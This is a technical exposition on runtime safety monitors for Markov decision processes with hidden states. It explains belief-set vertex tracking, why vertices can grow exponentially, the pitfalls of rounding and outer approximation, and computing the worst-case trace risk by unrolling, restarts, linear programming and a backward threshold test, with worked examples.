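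The belief set always has finitely many vertices. A *deterministic* one-step rule picks one action in each state, and there are finitely many such rules. Following a random rule is equivalent to drawing an action for every state in advance and then taking the one drawn for the current state, so a random rule is a mixture of deterministic rules. The old belief is a mixture of the old vertices. Multiplying out the two mixtures expresses every permissible $w$ as a mixture of finitely many special cases, each combining one old vertex with one deterministic rule.

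The linear step preserves these mixtures, and the projection changes only their proportions. Every new belief is therefore a mixture of *candidates*, the beliefs obtained by updating the old vertices with deterministic rules. Every vertex of the new set is a candidate, because any other belief in the set is a mixture of candidates. The first belief set has a single vertex, so the number of vertices stays finite after every reading.

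The monitor can also read off the trace risk from the vertices. The expected state risk $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s)$ is linear in $b$, so its value at a mixture is the average of the values at the beliefs that make up the mixture, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. The same holds for sets of distributions more generally. Cozman and Mauá (2020), in *Credal Networks*, state that the largest and smallest expectations over a closed convex set occur at vertices. They give an example with three outcomes whose probabilities satisfy $p_1\ge p_3$, $2p_1\ge p_2$, $p_1\le 2/3$ and $1/6\le p_3\le 1/3$. These constraints leave a pentagon with the corners

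$$\left(\tfrac{5}{18},\tfrac59,\tfrac16\right),\;\left(\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac14\right),\;\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right),\;\left(\tfrac23,0,\tfrac13\right),\;\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16\right).$$

If the three outcomes were hidden states with risks 0, 1/2 and 1, the expected risks at these five corners would be 4/9, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The maximum, 1/2, occurs at the second and third corners and at every point on the edge between them, so a monitor that checks only the corners finds it.

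Because the list of vertices is finite, one of them has the highest risk, so some scheduler always attains the trace risk. Tracing that vertex back through the updates shows that the agent made a definite choice at every step, based only on the current state and the number of steps so far. Junges and colleagues state separately that the maximum over deterministic schedulers that can count steps equals the maximum over all schedulers. In general, these schedulers need the counter. Suppose the dangerous state lasts for only one step and the agent can enter it at any time. To be there now, the agent has to wait in one state and then enter at the last step, which takes two different choices in the same state.

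### The example after the second "on"

The belief set after the observations off, on has the vertices 0 and 3/4. When the light comes on again, the monitor updates each vertex with both of the agent's choices in A.

| Old probability of B | Choice in A | Predicted A, B | Weight of A | Weight of B | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | move | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
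| 3/4 | stay | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/16 | 9/16 | 9/10 |
| 3/4 | move | 1/8, 7/8 | 1/32 | 21/32 | 21/22 |

The candidates are 0, 3/4, 9/10 and 21/22. Staying and then moving gives 3/4, and moving and then staying gives 9/10. Both values lie between 0 and 21/22, so only 0 and 21/22 are vertices. The belief set after off, on, on is therefore the interval from 0 to 21/22, and the trace risk is 21/22, or about 0.95. This is above the alarm threshold of 0.9, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor based on a fair coin toss at each step computed 5/6 and raised no alarm.

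Both 5/6 and 21/26, the value for the agent that tosses a coin once at the start, lie inside the interval. This agent chooses "always stay" or "always move" with equal probability, but the trace off, on, on is 5.5 times as likely under "always move". Given the trace, the odds that the agent is a mover are therefore 11 to 2. The resulting belief mixes the beliefs for the two strategies with these weights, so the probability of B is 11/13 × 21/22 = 21/26. With a differently biased coin, the agent could produce any probability of B between 0 and 21/22.

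After the observations "off, off, off", the same procedure gives a much smaller set. The second "off" leaves the vertices 0 and 1/4. The third produces the candidates 0, 1/4, 1/10 and 5/14, so the belief set is the interval from 0 to 5/14 and the trace risk is about 0.36.

The projection also shortens the list here. Suppose the monitor kept the unnormalised weights from the start and divided only when it needed to compute a risk. After off, on, on, the four sequences of choices would give A and B the weights (4, 0), (2, 6), (2, 18) and (1, 21), up to a common factor. These are the corners of a quadrilateral, so none of them is a mixture of the others. After division, only B's share of each pair remains, and two of the four shares lie between the other two.

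### The vertex-tracking algorithm

The monitor now has everything it needs to process a trace of any length without storing it:

1. Multiply the initial distribution by the likelihood of the first reading in each state, divide by the total, and store the result as the only vertex.
2. When a new reading arrives, combine each stored vertex with each deterministic one-step rule and compute the weights $u$.
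3. If the total weight of a combination is zero, drop it. Otherwise divide by the total and add the belief to the list of candidates, unless it is already there.
4. Remove every candidate that is a mixture of the candidates still on the list.
5. Calculate the expected state risk of each remaining candidate and report the largest. Store these candidates as the vertices for the next reading.

In the second step, the monitor only needs to consider the agent's options in states to which the vertex gives a positive probability. The monitor uses the state risk only in the last step, so if it had to report two kinds of danger, such as a collision and a runway overrun, it could use the same list of vertices for both.

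#### Readings that a scheduler makes impossible

The third step deals with schedulers under which the latest reading could not have occurred. The two-state example has none, since the light can be on in either state. If the light could never be on in A, the reading "on" would have a total weight of zero for an agent that stays in A. The monitor would drop this combination and keep only "move", which would then give B a probability of 1. Any agent that moves with positive probability would lead to the same belief, so the set would contain only that belief.

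Because Junges and colleagues treat zero divided by zero as zero, an impossible combination produces a function that is zero in every state. Every later update leaves this function unchanged, so the monitor can delete it.

Statisticians who work with sets of probability distributions do the same, using a method called *regular extension* that goes back to Walley in 1991. The method discards every model that gave the observed event a probability of zero, updates the others with Bayes' rule, and takes the lowest expectation among them. A monitor takes the highest instead, because it is meant to detect danger. *Efficient Computation of Updated Lower Expectations for Imprecise Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Chains* (2017) applies regular extension to hidden continuous-time processes whose probabilities are only partly known. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) justifies discarding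 models on the grounds that a probability measure must be at least partly wrong if it ruled out something that then happened.

If no combination survives the third step, no scheduler can explain the trace, so the model must be wrong. The formula for trace risk would then return 0, which an operator could mistake for safety, as with *Prevent*'s output on an unfamiliar pattern of events. Regular extension is also undefined in this case. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* considers either using the most cautious bound possible or keeping the estimate from the relevant local part of the model, and prefers the local estimate. There is good reason for a safety monitor to use the cautious bound instead, which here would mean reporting the largest state risk in the model, with a warning that the model doesn't fit the readings.

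#### Removing the interior beliefs

The fourth step asks whether a candidate $c$ is a mixture of the other candidates $c_1,\dots,c_k$. This means looking for numbers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ that satisfy

$$\lambda_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j\lambda_j=1,\qquad \sum_j\lambda_j\,c_j(s)=c(s)\ \text{ for every state } s.$$

If such numbers exist, $c$ is an *interior* belief and the monitor can delete it. The term also covers beliefs that lie on an edge between two vertices. In the two-state example, the monitor first deletes 3/4, because it equals 1/6 × 0 + 5/6 × 9/10. It then deletes 9/10, because it equals 2/35 × 0 + 33/35 × 21/22. No such numbers exist for 0 or 21/22.

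Junges and colleagues give these conditions to Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. The conditions are linear, so a linear programming solver could also check them. Standard geometric programs such as Quickhull, which find the corners of a set of points, would need substantial changes because they require the points to extend in every dimension of the space. A belief set may be only a line segment, even when the model has many states.

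The monitor's verdict is correct even without the fourth step. Every candidate is a belief that some scheduler produces, so keeping interior beliefs on the list uses more time and memory but can't push the reported risk above the trace risk. Deleting a vertex is more serious, because the monitor may then report too little risk, either now or after a later reading. Rounding errors can cause this when a vertex lies very close to a mixture of the others. An implementation can avoid the problem by using exact fractions, though these get longer as the trace does, or by keeping every candidate that might be a vertex.

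In the two-state example, removal keeps the list at two beliefs, since an interval has only two ends. Without it, a third "on" would bring the list to eight beliefs and a fourth to sixteen. With more hidden states, the belief set can have many more vertices, and each vertex can produce up to one candidate for each deterministic one-step rule. With ten possible states and two actions in each, that is up to 1,024 candidates per vertex.

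## How many beliefs must be kept

The number of deterministic one-step rules is the product, over all states, of the numbers of available actions. If the monitor holds $|V|$ vertices and state $s$ allows $|\mathit{Act}(s)|$ actions, the next list therefore has at most

$$|V|\cdot\prod_{s}|\mathit{Act}(s)|$$

candidates. At 1,024 candidates per vertex, a monitor that never removed interior beliefs could hold more than a billion after three updates.

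Removing interior candidates helps if most candidates are interior. The number that can be vertices depends on the geometry of the linear step. For one old belief, the unnormalised weights are a sum with one term for each old state, and the agent's choice in that state determines the term. The set of all such sums is a *Minkowski sum*. Fukuda and Weibel (2005), in *On f-vectors of Minkowski additions of convex polytopes*, note that a Minkowski sum has at most as many vertices as the product of the vertex counts of its parts. They also prove that some sums reach this maximum in three or more dimensions.

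The dimension here is the number of hidden states compatible with the new reading, and when it is small, the product greatly overestimates the number of vertices. *Maximal f-vectors of Minkowski sums of large numbers of polytopes* (2010) shows that in a fixed dimension $d$, the sum of $r$ parts with $n$ vertices each has at most on the order of $r^{d-1}n^{d-1}$ vertices. Suppose the system could have been in any of 20 states with two actions each, and the new reading leaves three possible states. One old belief then has 1,048,576 one-step rules, but they lead to at most 382 vertices. A precise sensor therefore keeps a single update manageable, although the vertices can still multiply over a long trace.

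### A small model with many vertices

Junges and colleagues show that in other models even the vertices are too numerous. For each whole number $n$, they construct a model with $2n+1$ states: a starting state and $n$ components, each with a "high" state $h_i$ and a "low" state $l_i$. From the start, the system moves to each of the other $2n$ states with equal probability. It then stays within its component, but at every step the agent either keeps it in its current state or switches it to the component's other state. All states produce the same reading, so the monitor can learn only the number of steps from the trace.

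When $n=3$, there is one belief after two readings, and it gives each of the six states probability 1/6. If the agent's first choice is to stay in $h_1$ and switch in $l_1$, all of the first component's probability, 1/3, ends up in $h_1$. The opposite rule puts it all in $l_1$. If the agent stays in both states or switches in both, each state keeps 1/6. Each component therefore has three possible outcomes, so the 64 deterministic one-step rules produce only 27 different beliefs. In 19 of these, at least one component has its probability split evenly, which makes the belief a mixture of others. The remaining eight are the vertices, and each corresponds to a string of three bits in which 1 stands for "high" and 0 for "low".

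| Bit string | States with probability 1/3 each |
|---|---|
| 000 | $l_1,\ l_2,\ l_3$ |
| 001 | $l_1,\ l_2,\ h_3$ |
| 010 | $l_1,\ h_2,\ l_3$ |
| 011 | $l_1,\ h_2,\ h_3$ |
| 100 | $h_1,\ l_2,\ l_3$ |
| 101 | $h_1,\ l_2,\ h_3$ |
| 110 | $h_1,\ h_2,\ l_3$ |
| 111 | $h_1,\ h_2,\ h_3$ |

The belief 101 is a vertex because it is not a mixture of other beliefs in the set. It gives $l_1$, $h_2$ and $l_3$ probability zero, so every belief in such a mixture would have to do the same. Each component always has total probability 1/3, so only 101 gives all three probability zero. The same argument works for the other seven.

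In an actual run, the system is in only one component, and the agent knows which. The monitor lacks this information, so each of its hypotheses has to specify what the agent would have done in all three components, which is why the choices multiply. Further readings lead back to the same eight beliefs, so the list grows with the size of the model, not the length of the trace. With $n=20$, the model has 41 states and the belief set has 1,048,576 vertices. With $n=30$, there are 61 states and more than a billion vertices.

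### Every vertex is the worst case for some risk

The monitor may keep a million beliefs, but it reports only the largest expected state risk among them. Whether it can drop some beliefs depends on when the engineer fixes the state risk. If the same monitor has to work with risk functions that an operator may specify later, it can't drop any vertex, because each vertex is the only belief with the largest expected risk under some choice of state risk.

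The argument is geometric. Let $v$ be a vertex, and let $Q$ be the set of all mixtures of the other vertices. Since $v$ lies outside $Q$, there is a point $q$ in $Q$ that is closest to $v$, at some positive distance. Let $c=v-q$ be the direction from $q$ to $v$. Then every $x$ in $Q$ satisfies

$$\sum_s c(s)\,x(s)\;\le\;\sum_s c(s)\,q(s)\;<\;\sum_s c(s)\,v(s).$$

If the first inequality failed for some $x$, a small step from $q$ towards $x$ would lead to a point of $Q$ closer to $v$ than $q$ is. The second holds because the two sides differ by the squared distance between $v$ and $q$. Some of the numbers $c(s)$ may be negative, which a state risk can't be, but adding a large enough constant to every $c(s)$ makes $c$ a valid state risk. Because the probabilities in a belief sum to one, this raises all the expected values equally, so the expected value is still highest at $v$ alone. Fukuda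 and Weibel call the set of all directions that single out a vertex in this way its *outer normal cone*.

For the vertex 101, a suitable state risk is 1 in $h_1$, $l_2$ and $h_3$, and 0 elsewhere. The expected state risk is 1 at 101 and falls by 1/3 for each bit in which another vertex differs from it, so a monitor that had dropped 101 would report 2/3.

### The environment's reply

Usually the engineer fixes the state risk before deployment. The monitor could then try to discard vertices whose risk is currently low. This works in the two-state example with the light, where the belief set is an interval whose upper end always leads to the upper end of the next interval. The monitor could drop the lower end and still report the correct trace risk after every reading.

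A monitor can't, in general, safely drop beliefs with a low risk, because later observations can turn one of them into the belief with the highest risk. Junges and colleagues prove that some models have $2^n$ vertices after some trace, and that every one of these vertices can matter in this way, even for a fixed state risk. They suggest reading the theorem as a game in which the monitor first drops a vertex of its choice and the environment then produces further observations. Whichever vertex the monitor drops, the environment can produce observations after which the monitor reports too little risk.

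An extension of the three-component model shows how the environment can win. At every step from the third reading on, the system locks in its current state with probability 1/2, whatever action the agent picks. A special reading signals the lock, and from then on the agent can't change anything. Three more readings follow, for components 1, 2 and 3 in turn, each H or L with equal probability. If the system is in the component a letter refers to and the letter doesn't match its state, the system moves to a safe final state. Otherwise it stays where it is. The state risk is 1 in the locked high and low states and 0 everywhere else.

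Before the lock, all eight vertices have a risk of 0, so risk does not distinguish them. Suppose the monitor drops 101, the lock closes at the next step, and the letters are H, L, H. An agent that had produced the belief 101 matches every letter, so the trace risk is 1. Each of the seven remaining beliefs has lost at least one component to the safe state, so the monitor reports 2/3. If it had dropped 010 instead, the letters L, H, L would have had the same effect.

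The loss from one missing vertex shrinks as the model grows. With 20 components it is only 1/20, and it occurs only if the letters spell one particular string out of about a million. But dropping one vertex barely shortens the list. Suppose the monitor keeps only 1,000 of the 1,048,576 vertices. For each vertex, 211 bit strings differ from it in at most two places, so whichever 1,000 are kept, at most 211,000 strings are that close to one of them. If the letters spell any other string, which happens about four times out of five, the monitor reports at most 17/20 when the trace risk is 1. With an alarm threshold of 0.9, it would miss the alarm.

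### Rounding small probabilities to zero

An engineer might also save work by rounding very small probabilities in a belief to zero, which leaves fewer states to track. Junges and colleagues use a model with five states and two readings, blue and orange, to show that this is unsafe. After two blue readings, the belief set has two vertices. One puts all its probability on the state $s_1$, and the other gives $s_1$ probability 3/4 and $s_3$ probability 1/4. Only $s_3$ can lead directly to a state that shows orange.

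Suppose the monitor rounds the 1/4 to zero. Both vertices then put all their probability on $s_1$. If the next reading is orange, the monitor rejects the trace as impossible and has no belief left. The correct belief set contains one belief, which gives two states probability 1/2 each. If either state is dangerous, the rounded monitor fails to detect the danger. The same failure occurs with any positive probability in place of 1/4, however small, because the orange reading rules out every state except $s_3$.

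An impossible reading reveals that something has gone wrong, but often no such reading occurs. Suppose the two-state example has no "move" option and the system starts in the dangerous state B with probability 1/100. Each reading of the light as on triples the odds of B, so ten in a row raise them from 1:99 to 59,049:99, a probability above 0.998. A monitor that had rounded the initial 1/100 to zero would still report a risk of 0, and none of the ten readings would contradict it, because the light can also be on in state A.

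Simplified beliefs have worked better in models without open choices. The classic result is *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (2013, first published in 1998), in which Boyen and Koller replace the exact belief with a compact approximation after every step. They prove that the random transitions of the process bring the exact and approximate beliefs closer together, so old errors fade and the expected error stays bounded. They measure the error by relative entropy, which is infinite if the approximation gives probability zero to a possible state, so the guarantee does not cover rounding to zero. The result also depends on randomness in the transitions. In the three-component model, the outcome of each of the agent's choices is certain, so different beliefs do not move closer together. A bound on the expected error also allows large errors on rare traces, which may be the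 ones a safety monitor is needed for.

*Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) introduces *belief clipping*, which lets a POMDP planner simplify beliefs and still compute a valid lower bound on the expected total reward it can achieve. Clipping replaces a belief with a simpler one nearby and adds a corrective value for the probability it cuts off. To keep the bound valid, the correction uses the lowest expected reward that the affected states could yield if the planner could see the state.

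A fixed correction of this kind would not be enough for a monitor. A planner averages over future readings, so a state with probability 1/100 can change its expected reward by at most 1/100 of the range of possible rewards. A monitor conditions on the readings that actually arrive, and these can raise that state's probability from 1/100 to 0.998. The monitor would have to keep adjusting the correction as readings arrive, which means still tracking the states it was meant to drop.

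For HMMs, Junges and colleagues mention a safe form of rounding, in which the monitor stores each probability with a fixed number of digits and always rounds up. The error grows over time, but it can only make the estimated risk too high. When updating the probabilities, the monitor has to divide by a number no larger than the true total, because dividing the rounded-up weights by their own total can push a state's probability below its true value.

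### Replacing the set by a larger, simpler one

Rounding up is a case of *outer approximation*. The monitor replaces the belief set with a larger set that contains it and is easier to store. After each reading, the monitor applies the same update rules to every belief in the larger set, so the result still contains every correct belief. The reported risk is the maximum over this larger set, so it is never below the trace risk. The monitor therefore raises an alarm whenever the exact monitor would, and sometimes raises additional alarms.

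One simple outer approximation stores a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability. After each reading, the monitor computes the largest and smallest updated probability of each state. Each bound is the maximum or minimum of a ratio of two linear expressions under linear constraints, which standard methods turn into a linear program. With 20 states, the monitor solves 40 linear programs per reading, however many vertices the exact set has.

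The three-component model shows how separate bounds on each state's probability can cause a false alarm. Every state in this model has a probability between 0 and 1/3. Suppose only the first component is dangerous, with a state risk of 1 in both $h_1$ and $l_1$. The correct trace risk is 1/3, since that component always has a total probability of 1/3. But the separate bounds don't require the probabilities of $h_1$ and $l_1$ to sum to 1/3. They also allow a belief with 1/3 in each, so the monitor reports a risk of 2/3, which is a false alarm if the threshold is 1/2. Such errors can build up, since each update starts from a set of beliefs that is already too large.

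The coarsest useful choice is the set of all beliefs over the states that are still possible. The maximum risk over this set is the largest risk of any of those states, which is exactly the verdict of the monitor that ignores probabilities. Many shapes lie between this set and the exact one. Engineers have long used some of them in *set-membership filtering*, where they know bounds on a system's errors but no probabilities, and track a region that must contain the true state. *A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering* (2015) shows that this amounts to applying Bayes' rule to every member of a set of probability distributions. When the exact region has too many corners, engineers enclose it in a parallelotope (a slanted box) or a zonotope (a Minkowski sum of line segments).

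Outer approximation can also prove a system safe before deployment. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019) encloses every belief a POMDP could reach. It does this with Lyapunov functions, which engineers normally use to prove that a physical system stays stable. If the enclosure contains no unsafe belief, the system is safe. A monitor needs a tighter enclosure because it has to distinguish one trace from another.

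Skurka and colleagues call a monitor *cautious* if it never reports a lower value than an ideal monitor would, and they look for the cautious monitor whose reports are closest to the ideal on average. If the trace risk serves as the ideal, every outer approximation is cautious, including one that always reports the highest state risk in the model. Only closeness to the ideal then distinguishes a useful monitor from one that always reports this maximum.

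### Vertices and constraints

The exponential lower bound concerns monitors that list vertices explicitly. It doesn't show that the belief set is complicated, and in the family with $2n+1$ states it is very simple. From the third reading on, the set consists of all beliefs that satisfy

$$b(h_i)\ge 0,\qquad b(l_i)\ge 0,\qquad b(h_i)+b(l_i)=\tfrac1n\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n.$$

For $n=20$, these 40 inequalities and 20 equations replace more than a million vertices. The trace risk also follows directly from them. The worst case puts all of each component's probability on its riskier state, so the trace risk is the average over the components of the larger of $r(h_i)$ and $r(l_i)$. The set is an $n$-dimensional cube. Fukuda and Weibel use cubes to show how much the two descriptions can differ in size, since a $d$-dimensional cube has $2^d$ vertices but only $2d$ flat sides.

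But constraints aren't always the shorter description. The higher-dimensional relatives of the octahedron have only $2d$ vertices but $2^d$ sides. The monitor would also have to update its constraints after every reading by eliminating the old belief and the agent's choice from them, which can greatly increase their number. According to *Maximal f-vectors of Minkowski sums of large numbers of polytopes*, in 2010 nobody knew the maximum number of sides of a Minkowski sum beyond three dimensions, even for two parts in four dimensions. Junges and colleagues leave open whether a monitor can build a concise set of constraints and update it efficiently at every step.

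The monitor could avoid elimination by keeping the old probabilities and choices as extra variables and adding constraints with each reading. The description would then grow only in proportion to the length of the trace, but the monitor would no longer be filtering, because it would have to store the past. The monitoring problem is only to decide whether one number exceeds a threshold, which requires much less than a belief set. An algorithm can do this in polynomial time without listing any vertices.

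## Computing the worst-case risk without storing the set

The belief set of the 20-component model has more than a million vertices because each vertex is a combination of 20 choices. These choices don't affect one another, so a monitor that needs only the highest risk can make them one at a time, with 20 comparisons.

In any MDP, the action that maximises the probability of reaching a target by a deadline depends only on the current state and the time left, so an algorithm can choose it separately for each combination of the two. In the 20-component model, a trace of 100 readings involves fewer than 8,000 transitions. The trace risk is harder to maximise because it is a conditional probability, and a scheduler influences both how likely the danger is and how likely the readings are. The algorithm therefore removes the condition before maximising.

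### Starting over when the readings don't match

Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, build a larger MDP in which the trace risk is the ordinary probability of reaching a target. The construction has three steps:

1. Split every state that can produce several readings into one state per reading. In the two-state example, A becomes "A with the light on" and "A with the light off". A transition that led to A with probability 1/2 now leads to the first with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 and to the second with probability 3/8.
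2. Copy the split model once per time step, so that every transition leads from one copy to the next. This is called *unrolling*. From a state in the last copy, the run moves to the target with a probability equal to the state risk, and otherwise to a safe end state. If some state risks are greater than 1, divide all of them, and the alarm threshold, by the largest.
3. Send every run whose latest reading contradicts the trace back to the start, where it begins again.

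After the second step, the trace risk is a *conditional reachability probability*, the probability of reaching the target given that the run matches the trace. The third step removes the condition.

In the two-state example, the trace is off, on, on. The first reading has the same probability under every scheduler, so each attempt can begin in A just after it. Suppose the agent always moves. An attempt then matches the trace and ends in B with probability 21/64, matches it and ends in A with probability 1/64, and goes back to the start with probability 42/64. The probability $p$ of eventually reaching the target satisfies

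$$p=\tfrac{21}{64}+\tfrac{42}{64}\,p,$$

so $p=21/22$, the same value that the belief update gave.

Statisticians call this *rejection sampling*. To sample from a conditional distribution, they draw from the unconditional one and throw away every sample that violates the condition. The discarded runs don't affect the proportion of dangerous runs among those that remain.

An agent can't raise the risk by changing its strategy from one attempt to the next. Its overall probability of reaching the target is a weighted average of the risks under the strategies it uses, which can't exceed the largest of those risks. The agent therefore needs only one fixed action for each state of the unrolled model. Each of these states includes the time step, so deterministic schedulers that count steps are enough to attain the trace risk.

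The restart idea comes from *Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2014). The earlier method for MDPs went through the possible schedulers and took exponential time, and a 2011 doctoral thesis suggested that the problem was inherently hard. Baier and colleagues proved that it can be solved in polynomial time, for any target and any condition that requires the run to reach certain states. Their general construction lets the agent restart wherever a run could loop forever without meeting the condition. In an unrolled model, every attempt ends after the last reading at the latest, so this complication does not arise.

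### How hard the monitoring problem is

The unrolled model contains at most one copy of the split model per reading, plus the two end states. Linear programming finds the highest probability of reaching a target in polynomial time, so the monitoring problem can be solved in polynomial time too. Junges and colleagues prove that it is *P-complete* for positive thresholds, which means that every problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into a monitoring problem. Computer scientists therefore don't expect to find an algorithm that uses very little memory or runs dramatically faster on many processors.

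The running time is polynomial in the length of the trace, and a trace of a million readings is a million symbols long. Deciding how likely an MDP is to reach a target within a given number of steps is generally much harder, because a short input can describe a very long run. A step limit of one million, for example, takes only seven digits to write down.

The problem is even easier when the threshold is zero. The risk is positive if at least one path matches the trace and ends in a state with positive risk. An algorithm can guess such a path step by step, storing only the current state, the next state and a counter.

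The result also depends on the state risk being a property of the last state alone. If the engineer instead wanted the expected total damage since the start, given the trace, the agent's worst choice would depend on the damage so far. This is because the expectation rises when runs with heavy damage match the trace and runs with light damage contradict it. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) proves that comparing such a conditional expectation with a threshold is PSPACE-complete, even in models without loops. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

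Unlike filtering, unrolling requires the monitor to keep the whole trace. Junges and colleagues note that its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the trace even in the best case. The monitor can't settle its conclusions about the agent's early choices, because a new reading can change which of them were the worst. In the extended component model, the monitor can identify the most dangerous early choices from the letters H, L, H only after the agent has made them. If the monitor solves the problem again after each of 500 readings, it processes 125,250 copies of the model in total, while a filter performs 500 updates.

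### A linear program without the loops

It is also possible to write the trace risk directly as a linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. Let the trace be $z_0\dots z_n$. For a given scheduler, let $x_i(s,a)$ be the probability that the system produces the readings $z_0\dots z_i$, is in state $s$ at step $i$, and the agent then chooses $a$. Let $y(s)$ be the probability that the system produces the whole trace and ends in $s$. The expected state risk given the trace is then

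$$\frac{\sum_s r(s)\,y(s)}{\sum_s y(s)}.$$

This ratio isn't linear, but it stays the same if we multiply every $x_i(s,a)$ and $y(s)$ by the same positive number $t$. We can choose $t$ so that the final weights sum to one, and the denominator disappears. The linear program is to maximise $\sum_s r(s)\,y(s)$ subject to

$$\sum_a x_0(s,a)=t\cdot\iota(s)\cdot\mathit{obs}(s)(z_0),$$

$$\sum_a x_i(s',a)=\mathit{obs}(s')(z_i)\sum_{s,a}x_{i-1}(s,a)\,P(s,a)(s')\qquad(1\le i<n),$$

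$$y(s')=\mathit{obs}(s')(z_n)\sum_{s,a}x_{n-1}(s,a)\,P(s,a)(s'),\qquad \sum_s y(s)=1,$$

with no variable below zero. The scale $t$ is itself one of the variables.

The constraints treat probability as a flow, in which the probability arriving in a state, multiplied by the probability of the reading there, must equal the probability leaving it through the agent's actions. Requiring the final weights to sum to one has the same effect as the projection, but is applied only once, at the end of the trace. This condition also excludes schedulers that make the trace impossible, since their final weights are all zero and cannot sum to one for any $t$.

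Every other scheduler gives a solution of the program. Conversely, every solution gives a scheduler that at step $i$ in state $s$ chooses $a$ with probability

$$\frac{x_i(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x_i(s,a')}.$$

If the denominator is zero, any choice will do. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) derived a scheduler from the solution of a linear program in the same way. They studied agents with several targets, where raising the probability of reaching one may lower the probability of reaching another. Their variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state.

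The variables $x_i(s,a)$ have the same meaning in the restart model, where they count matching partial runs over all attempts. The scale $t$ is the expected number of attempts, which is one divided by the probability of the trace. In the two-state example, again with attempts starting just after the first reading, the optimal solution has $t=32/11$, or about 2.9 attempts, and the final weights are 1/22 for A and 21/22 for B. But $t$ can be very large. It exceeds a billion if each of 30 readings has probability 1/2.

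### Why restarts are slow and sometimes wrong

Model checkers seldom use linear programming for large models, because iterative methods are usually faster. The most common method, *value iteration*, starts by setting the probability of reaching the target to zero in every state outside the target. It then repeatedly recalculates each state's probability from those of its successors, and stops when the probabilities barely change.

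This works badly on a model that almost always returns to the start. With the 30 readings above, a complete attempt raises the computed risk by less than a billionth. A solver that stops when no value changes by more than a millionth could therefore report a risk close to zero for a system that is almost certainly in danger. Other solvers avoid this error but need more computation. *Optimistic value iteration* guesses an upper bound and checks that it is valid, and *exact policy iteration* repeatedly evaluates a scheduler using exact fractions and improves it.

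The loops slowed the computation even in the first experiments. In 2014, Baier and colleagues analysed a model of two wireless senders with about five million states. Computing the highest conditional probability of four collisions, given two, took 165 seconds. The corresponding unconditional probabilities took 13 and 19 seconds.

### Testing one threshold in a single backward pass

*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loops. Bayes' rule expresses the trace risk as a ratio, but dividing the largest possible numerator by the largest possible denominator can give the wrong answer, because different schedulers may attain the two maxima. The trace off, off, off in the two-state example shows this. The table again leaves out the first reading.

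| Agent's choices | Pr(in B and trace) | Pr(trace) | Pr(in B, given trace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 0 | 36/64 | 0 |
| stay, move | 6/64 | 24/64 | 1/4 |
| move, stay | 2/64 | 20/64 | 1/10 |
| move, move | 5/64 | 14/64 | 5/14 |

The largest numerator is 6/64 and the largest denominator is 36/64, so dividing them gives 1/6. The correct trace risk is 5/14, more than twice as high, and comes from a scheduler that reaches neither maximum.

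Češka and colleagues instead ask whether the ratio exceeds a given number $\lambda$. For a scheduler under which the trace is possible, multiplying by the positive number $\Pr_\sigma(\tau)$ gives

$$\frac{\Pr_\sigma(\text{danger and }\tau)}{\Pr_\sigma(\tau)}>\lambda\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\text{danger and }\tau)-\lambda\,\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\tau)>0.$$

"Danger" here means reaching the target in the unrolled model. Some scheduler satisfies the left side exactly when $V(\lambda)$, the maximum of the right-hand expression over all schedulers, is positive. The expression contains no division, so an algorithm can maximise it like an ordinary expected reward. A run that matches the trace and ends in state $s$ earns $r(s)-\lambda$, and a run that contradicts the trace ends with zero reward and doesn't restart.

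The unrolled model without restarts is *acyclic*: a run never returns to an earlier state. The monitor can therefore calculate the values from the last reading back to the first:

$$v_n(s)=\mathit{obs}(s)(z_n)\,(r(s)-\lambda),$$

$$v_i(s)=\mathit{obs}(s)(z_i)\,\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a)(s')\,v_{i+1}(s')\qquad(i<n).$$

$V(\lambda)$ is the sum of the values $v_0(s)$ weighted by the initial distribution. The pass uses each transition of the unrolled model once, so the test takes time proportional to the size of that model.

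The next table applies the test to the trace off, on, on, with one column for each threshold. In each maximum, the first number belongs to "stay" and the second to "move". The last row omits the factor 3/4 for the first reading because it doesn't affect the sign.

| Step and state | $\lambda=0.9$ | $\lambda=0.96$ |
|---|---|---|
| Second "on", A | 1/4 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.225 | 1/4 × (0 − 0.96) = −0.24 |
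| Second "on", B | 3/4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.075 | 3/4 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.03 |
| First "on", A | 1/4 × max(−0.225, −0.075) = −0.01875 | 1/4 × max(−0.24, −0.105) = −0.02625 |
| First "on", B | 3/4 × 0.075 = 0.05625 | 3/4 × 0.03 = 0.0225 |
| Start, A | max(−0.01875, 0.01875) = 0.01875 | max(−0.02625, −0.001875) = −0.001875 |

With $\lambda=0.9$ the result is positive, so the trace risk is above 0.9 and the monitor raises an alarm. With $\lambda=0.96$ it is negative, so the risk is below 0.96. Both results agree with the correct value of 21/22, or about 0.955.

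The values shrink as the trace gets longer, because each reading multiplies them by a probability. The test uses only the sign of the result, so an implementation can multiply all the values at one step by any positive constant to keep them in a convenient range.

### From a test to a number

A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold needs only one test per reading. If an operator wants to see the risk itself, the monitor can find it by *bisection*. It starts with the bounds 0 and 1, tests the midpoint, and replaces one of the bounds according to the result. Each test halves the interval, so 20 tests find the risk to within one millionth.

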